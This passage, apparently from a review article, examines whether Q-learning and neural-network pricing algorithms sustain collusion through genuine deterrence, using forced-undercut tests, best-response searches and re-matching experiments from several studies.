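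That is roughly where one would expect cooperation from the last column, since only R = 48 has a boundary below 1. The match is suggestive at most, because exploration fades in these simulations and the boundary assumes that it does not. Still, the results show that a cooperative equilibrium can exist over a wide range of discount factors without the algorithms finding it.

People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the versions where both often cooperated, people mostly used tit-for-tat, grim trigger, or close variants of them. The algorithms also used tit-for-tat but hardly ever grim trigger, and they often learned win-stay, lose-shift, which is rare among people. Under another of their strategies, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, a player prices high only if both players priced low in the previous round. Two players who follow it alternate between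 joint high and joint low prices, as Bertrand and colleagues' learners did under lose-shift, so they cooperate in only half the rounds. At R = 48, each earns an average of 36.5 per round, compared with 48 if both always priced high.

These strategies depend on how the algorithms train. In the main experiment, each algorithm faced the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rotated partners within larger groups, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became common. The profits and the discount factor were unchanged, so neither can explain the change.

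Another difference between the two halves of the experiment is that the discount factor δ determines how long each game lasts for people, but is only a number in the algorithms' update rule. People's learning may well depend on the length of a game, but it has no direct counterpart to the fraction α(1 − δ). Cooperation can therefore rise with δ for different reasons in the two groups, even when their formal incentives are identical.

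### Patience in training and patience in judging a deviation

An algorithm can also learn without a discount factor. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick trains neural-network learners that maximise their average profit per period. One reason is that ordinary values of δ make little sense for firms that reprice often. If a period lasts half an hour, a δ of 0.99 gives profits one year ahead a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁷. A realistic δ would be so close to 1 that the Q-values would become enormous and cause numerical problems. Frick adds that discounted profit is not a well-defined objective once a neural network replaces the table of Q-values.

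These learners still estimate the value of each price, but they measure profits relative to the long-run average:

value of a price = profit − average profit + value of the next state

Suppose that both firms in the two-price game follow win-stay, lose-shift and earn an average of 10. An undercut brings 2 more than the average in the first period and 6 less in the second, after which cooperation resumes. Undercutting is therefore worth 4 less than continuing to price high. The learner gives the later loss full weight, as an extremely patient firm would. One undercut and one period of punishment do not change the average over infinitely many periods, so the long-run average alone would not distinguish the two choices.

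In Frick's simulations, high prices could emerge within about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. In 36 percent of the tested cases, the rival's response made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the others, deviating typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These punishments did not come from a discount factor in the learning rule, so Q-learning's dependence on δ does not extend to all algorithms.

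An analyst can separately calculate whether a deviation is profitable at any discount factor. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the undercut above changes discounted profit by 2 − 6δ, so it is profitable for a firm with a δ below 1/3 and unprofitable for a more patient one, whatever δ the algorithms used in training. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, suppose that two trained firms respond to an undercut from the monopoly price by charging the Nash price for one period. The undercutting firm gains 0.074 now and loses 0.115 in the next period. Its discounted profit would rise by 0.017 with a δ of 0.5 and fall by 0.035 with a δ of 0.95.

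Varying δ while holding the trained strategies fixed changes only the weight of the later loss. Retraining the algorithms at every δ also changes how quickly they learn, how much of their early experience they retain and which punishments they learn.

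## Testing whether a deviation pays against trained algorithms

Once two algorithms have finished learning, researchers can fix their Q-tables, test deviations and add up the resulting profits. Most of this work uses the 15-price duopoly of the earlier simulations, with one period of memory and δ = 0.95. Whether deviating is profitable depends on which deviations the researchers allow.

### Forcing one undercut

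Calvano and colleagues started each pair at the prices it had settled on and forced one firm to undercut for one period, at the price that was the best one-period reply to its rival's usual price. The rival followed its table throughout, and the deviating firm went back to its table in the next period. They compared the deviating firm's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the undercut. This comparison tests whether the deterrence inequality, T − R ≤ δ(W − W′), holds when W′ is calculated from the prices in both firms' tables.

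The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and on average it lowered discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. The rival cut its price in the next period, and in most cases the low prices ended after five to seven periods. Calvano and colleagues also tried other forced prices. The next table shows the average results for pairs in which both firms had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price.

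| Forced price | Rival's next price | Deviating firm's next price | Change in discounted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | −4% |
| 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.56 | −3% |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 | −3% |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.58 | −3% |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 | −3% |

Both firms move to about 1.55, still above the Nash price of 1.47, whatever the size of the undercut. This uniform response is compatible with equilibrium, since Abreu proved that a punishment need not depend on the size of the deviation.

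Calvano and colleagues interpret the pattern as a reward-punishment scheme. They argue that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot, whereas after a small cut, such as from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms cut their prices much further. This argument would be stronger for a smooth system than for a lookup table, in which two neighbouring states can lead to very different prices. Calvano and colleagues also found that, across learning and exploration rates, harsher punishments correlated with higher profits (0.76).

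High prices can also persist when undercutting is profitable. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave the market at random, punishments were mild and undercutting was profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. The profit index fell below 0.6 but stayed far above the competitive level.

### How close the learned prices come to best replies

A forced undercut tests only one kind of deviation. Calvano and colleagues therefore also estimated the Q-loss, the percentage of profit each firm gave up by not playing a best reply to its rival's fixed strategy. The Q-loss averaged 0.2 percent in the states that the firms visited. In about half of the sessions neither firm lost anything, and Calvano and colleagues classify these sessions as Nash equilibria. The share of such sessions was 67 percent among pairs of firms that had settled on constant prices, 29 percent among those alternating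 between two pairs of prices, and under 3 percent among those in longer cycles.

Across all 225 states, the average Q-loss was 1.8 percent, and the firms very rarely reached a subgame perfect equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even a very clever opponent would have little room to exploit the trained algorithms.

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a similar check on firms that sell identical products and take turns setting prices. Each firm sees only its rival's current price, so with seven possible prices, a Q-table has just 49 entries.

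Klein finds the best reply by fixing the rival's strategy and applying the Q-learning update to every entry until the values stop changing. This method covers every possible plan, including those that exploit the rival in states the firms would otherwise never visit. In 667 of 1,000 runs, neither firm could gain by switching to another plan and both earned more than the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, both charged the monopoly price.

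Klein then forced a deviation in those 241 runs. It set off several rounds of price cuts before one firm jumped back to the monopoly price, and the deviating firm lost money overall. This loss was expected, because these pairs had already passed a check against every possible plan. The forced deviation shows how the rival's response produces the loss.

This is good evidence that Q-learners can learn genuine deterrence in a small game. With 25 prices, however, almost no runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Typically one firm played a best reply, while the other repeatedly bore the cost of raising its price first after a long decline. In the seven-price market, average profits rose as firms became more patient (higher δ), but the share of runs ending in a Nash equilibrium fell, and learning broke down when δ was very close to 1.

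### Searching for the best deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a full best-reply check in the 15-price market on 1,024 pairs, each trained for two million periods. The average price index was 0.67. They first repeated the forced-undercut test and got much the same result as Calvano and colleagues. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

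On average, the undercut raised profit by 0.035 in the first period and lowered discounted profit afterwards by 0.208, a net loss of 0.173. It was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. At a common price of 1.775, the average before the undercut, each firm's discounted profit is about 6.4, so the net loss is just under 3 percent of that profit, close to the original estimate.

As in Klein's check, they then held the rival's table fixed and used dynamic programming to find the most profitable of all possible plans.

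This plan earned 17.5 percent more than the trained strategy on average. The median gain was 16.2 percent and the largest was 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best reply. Both firms were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so that pair was the only Nash equilibrium.

### Why one undercut loses and a longer plan gains

Adding a middle price to the running example shows how both results can hold. Suppose each firm earns 7 when both charge the middle price, and a firm that prices low against it earns 11. After an undercut, the rival charges the middle price for as long as the firm keeps pricing low. The firm's own table also prescribes the middle price after an undercut, and once both have charged it they return to the high price. At δ = 0.9, the firm's options are worth:

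| Plan | Profit in each period | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pricing high | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 100 |
| Price low once, then follow the table | 12, 7, 10, 10, … | 99.3 |
| Price low twice, then follow the table | 12, 11, 7, 10, … | 100.5 |
| Price low for ever | 12, 11, 11, 11, … | 111 |

The forced-undercut test compares only the first two rows and shows a loss from undercutting, but a search over all plans shows that the best response yields a gain of 11 percent.

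The one-shot deviation principle explains the discrepancy. It rules out every profitable plan only if no single deviation is profitable after any history, but the forced undercut starts only from the prices the firms normally charge. In this example, the mistake is in the state that follows an undercut. The firm's table sets the middle price there, which is worth 7 + 0.9 × 100 = 97, but pricing low once more before returning to the table is worth 11 + 0.9 × 97 = 98.3. A firm that corrected this mistake would find the original undercut profitable too.

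A single undercut gains 2 now and loses 3 next period, so it is profitable only if the discount factor δ is below 2/3. Pricing low forever earns more than 10 in every period, so it is profitable at any δ. Retaliation cannot deter even a very patient firm if the firm still earns more during the retaliation than it did by cooperating.

The gains in the trained pairs are too large to come from ordinary undercutting alone. At a common price of 1.775, a firm earns about 0.32 per period. Undercutting a rival that never reacted would add 0.035 per period, or only about 11 percent. The average gain is 17.5 percent, which suggests that many best plans also steer the rival into states where it charges more than usual. Part of the average may also come from firms whose trained strategies earned unusually little.

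Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the missed gains to fading exploration. The firms spend more and more time near their usual prices, so their Q-table entries for other prices reflect a few early trials or the starting values. Even the entries for prices a firm tried often may be misleading, because many of those trials took place while the rival was still changing its strategy. A firm could therefore have tried every price and still not have learned what a sustained deviation would earn against the rival's final strategy.

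### Two readings of the Q-loss

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the Q-loss measures only the gain from changing one price on the usual path and then following the learned strategy. If so, a Q-loss of 0.2 percent is consistent with a best-response gain of 17.5 percent, for the same reason as in the three-price example.

The description by Calvano and colleagues supports both readings. They say they compare each strategy with a best response to the rival's, which suggests a full search. But they obtain the Q-values by solving a set of linear equations. The equations are linear if the firm's own future prices are fixed along with its rival's, but not if the firm chooses the best future price in every state.

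If the Q-loss did come from a full search, about half of the original sessions would be Nash equilibria, compared with one pair in 1,024 in the later study. Differences in training might explain part of that gap. A full best-reply calculation on sessions trained with the original program, which is public, would show how many of them are Nash equilibria.

### Retaliation against price increases

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin found that price increases set off the same price wars as price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this test by forcing one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and both firms then returned to their old prices.

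A firm that raises its price alone already loses sales, so it makes no gain that a punishment could remove. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include punishment of price increases, but they know of no documented case of people colluding this way. They also shifted the available prices below the Nash level. The algorithms then punished increases towards the Nash price, although a higher price from one firm brings more customers to the other.

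In *Algorithmic collusion*, a direct reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) argue that the collusion is still genuine. Grim trigger also responds to any departure from the agreed price, upward or downward. But they find it puzzling that algorithms would learn this by trial and error.

The reply is right about deterrence, because whether an undercut is profitable depends only on what follows it. However, the price-increase test weakens an inference from the original experiment. The rival lowers its price after almost any unexpected change, so a lower price after an undercut is not evidence that its strategy distinguishes undercutting from other changes.

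### Returning to the old price

The return to high prices is even weaker evidence of a punishment scheme. With both tables fixed, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually settle or repeat a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89 percent), every state led to the same long-run prices, so those pairs would return to those prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same property in 92 percent of their sessions.

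For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave 1,024 pairs of firms tables of random numbers. These pairs still returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, taking 14 periods on average. Trained pairs returned in 99 percent of trials and took about five periods. Training therefore makes the return faster and more reliable, but pairs often return without any learning.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this return to the high price as evidence against a punishment mechanism. But two firms that follow win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from every state, and their strategies can form a subgame perfect equilibrium. The return is therefore compatible with effective deterrence, so testing for deterrence requires calculating whether a deviation is profitable.

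Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that even an unprofitable undercut, followed by retaliation and a return to high prices, does not establish an equilibrium. Their counterexample has two prices:

- Firm A prices low after it has undercut firm B, and high in every other state.
- Firm B prices low after firm A has undercut it, and high in every other state.

With the running example's profits and δ = 0.9, A loses 3.4 in discounted profit if it undercuts, the same amount as against a rival following win-stay, lose-shift. It earns 12 in the first period and 4 in the next, when both firms price low, and then cooperation resumes. But if B undercuts, A keeps pricing high, so B could earn 12 in every period, for a discounted total of 120. The two strategies are therefore not an equilibrium.

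Forcing B to undercut as well would have exposed the problem, since B gains 2 from a single undercut, so a reliable test must cover both firms in each pair. Den Boer and colleagues also object that average price paths can hide pairs that behave quite differently. They recommend testing permanent price changes in both directions.

Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 two-price simulations at δ = 0.95 and checked whether each ended in an equilibrium. About 41 percent of the runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift, with 2 percent in grim trigger and 4 percent in always pricing low. The other 53 percent did not end in an equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, far more often than the runs ending in a collusive equilibrium could explain.

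This result complements the 15-price study by showing that, even in a game with only eight Q-values per firm, some pairs learn strategies that deter every deviation while others keep prices high without such strategies. The share of each depends on the learning settings. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade a hundred times faster, only about 1 percent of runs reached win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger.

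### Facing an unfamiliar rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested how trained firms respond to a rival certain to punish undercutting. They paired each firm with a program that plays grim trigger, started both at a cooperative price, and switched learning off. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 firms (77 percent) had undercut the program and triggered permanent Nash pricing.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the firms have no working model of their opponent. The test shows that the firms cannot recognise a threat that would make cooperation worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence on whether their original partner deterred them. Many firms had settled on a different price during training, so the starting state was unfamiliar and their tables could prescribe a price cut there for no strategic reason.

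When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired firms from separate training runs, the average price index fell from 0.669 in the original pairs to 0.134 in 2,000 new ones, a collapse much like the one in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's experiment. The index was about the same, at 0.138, for firms whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the price level is not the main cause.

This test is adapted from Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who in 2022 paired trained firms with new partners in a version of the market with 20 prices. The new pairs priced near the Nash level on average, which the researchers attributed to overfitting to the training partner. However, prices stayed high in the new pairs when each firm could see only its own last price.

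That exception matters for deterrence because a firm that sees only its own last price cannot tell that its rival has undercut it, and so cannot retaliate. High prices can therefore survive re-matching without deterrence. Deterrence can also exist where high prices do not survive re-matching. Suppose one pair follows grim trigger at a price of 1.78 and another does so at 1.85, and both pairs are in equilibrium. If a firm from one pair is matched with a firm from the other, each treats its new rival's price as a deviation, and both charge the Nash price forever. Re-matching therefore tests whether a strategy carries over to a new rival, but does not show whether undercutting the old one pays.

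Firms that keep learning can rebuild cooperation. In Calvano and colleagues' re-matching experiment, firms kept learning but no longer explored at random. After re-matching, the average profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at somewhat lower profits.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues (2023) argue that the type of exploration largely determines whether collusion is genuine (sustained by punishment) or spurious (in which firms overlook a profitable undercut). They compare random exploration with optimistic initialization, in which every starting value is too high. Each time a firm tries a price, that price's Q-value falls, so the firm moves on to other prices without random experiments.

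They ran both versions in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Under random exploration, memoryless firms almost always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Under optimistic initialization, these firms settled on much higher prices, although they could not punish each other.

Firms with one period of memory gave a similar result when the discount factor δ was close to zero, so that future punishment hardly mattered. Random exploration led to competitive prices, and optimistic initialization led to high ones. As δ rose, the randomly exploring firms also raised their prices, and the most patient earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. When Calvano and colleagues forced deviations, these patient firms punished them. The firms trained with optimistic initialization did not punish deviations, whether they had no memory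 or had one period of memory and a δ near zero.

The comparison shows that patience matters more when firms explore at random. But the classification relies on forced deviations and earlier evidence that learned strategies are close to optimal. It does not include a search for the best plan against each rival.

With that search added, the same pair can fit both definitions. The typical pair in the 2026 study deters a single undercut, so its collusion is genuine with respect to that deviation, but it misses a longer plan that would earn more, which makes its collusion spurious with respect to the best deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call such deterrence incomplete, which fits their evidence better than their stronger claim that prices stay high "not because deviation is punished". In 92 percent of pairs, the retaliation costs a firm more than its undercut gained, which could help keep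 prices high while the firms are still experimenting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each firm is right about what happens on the usual path but may be wrong about everything else. They offer this as an interpretation but do not prove it.

A separate objection is that all these tests start counting profit after training has finished. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at δ = 0.95, everything a firm earns after its first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1 percent of its discounted profit. Training takes hundreds of thousands of periods. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. This bears on whether a firm would choose to train such an algorithm in a live market, but not on whether deviating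 pays once training is over.

### Limits of the best-response evidence

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) changed the original training procedure for their main population. They stopped every run after two million periods and moved the firms to a random state every 10,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues had used no resets and continued each run until the firms' strategies stopped changing.

To see whether this explained the result, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. A single undercut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average, so the shorter training does not fully explain the missed profit. The drop from 17.5 percent suggests that longer training may remove some of it, but five pairs are too few to estimate how large the missed profit usually is.

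The procedure probably matters more in larger tables. With 100 possible prices, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average price index of 0.24. If both firms charged the corresponding price, their profit index would be about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues let the firms learn until they settled and reported a profit index of 0.70 with the same number of prices.

The best-response figures also come from one demand model and one discount factor. Klein shows that the number of prices and δ can both change how often firms reach a true equilibrium. Researchers could reassess the existing tables at other discount factors without retraining. For example, if the later losses from a single undercut were spread evenly over five periods, the average undercut would break even at a δ of about 0.42. Researchers would have to recalculate the gain from the best plan at each δ, because the plan itself may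 change.

The 17.5 percent gain depends on the rival never changing its strategy and on the deviating firm knowing all 225 of the rival's responses. A real firm would have to discover those responses, perhaps through costly experiments. A rival that was still learning might also change its prices once the deviation began to reduce its profit. At δ = 0.95, the first 59 periods account for 95 percent of the value of a constant stream of profit, so a rival that adjusted within a few periods could remove most of the gain, while one that took several hundred would leave it almost intact.
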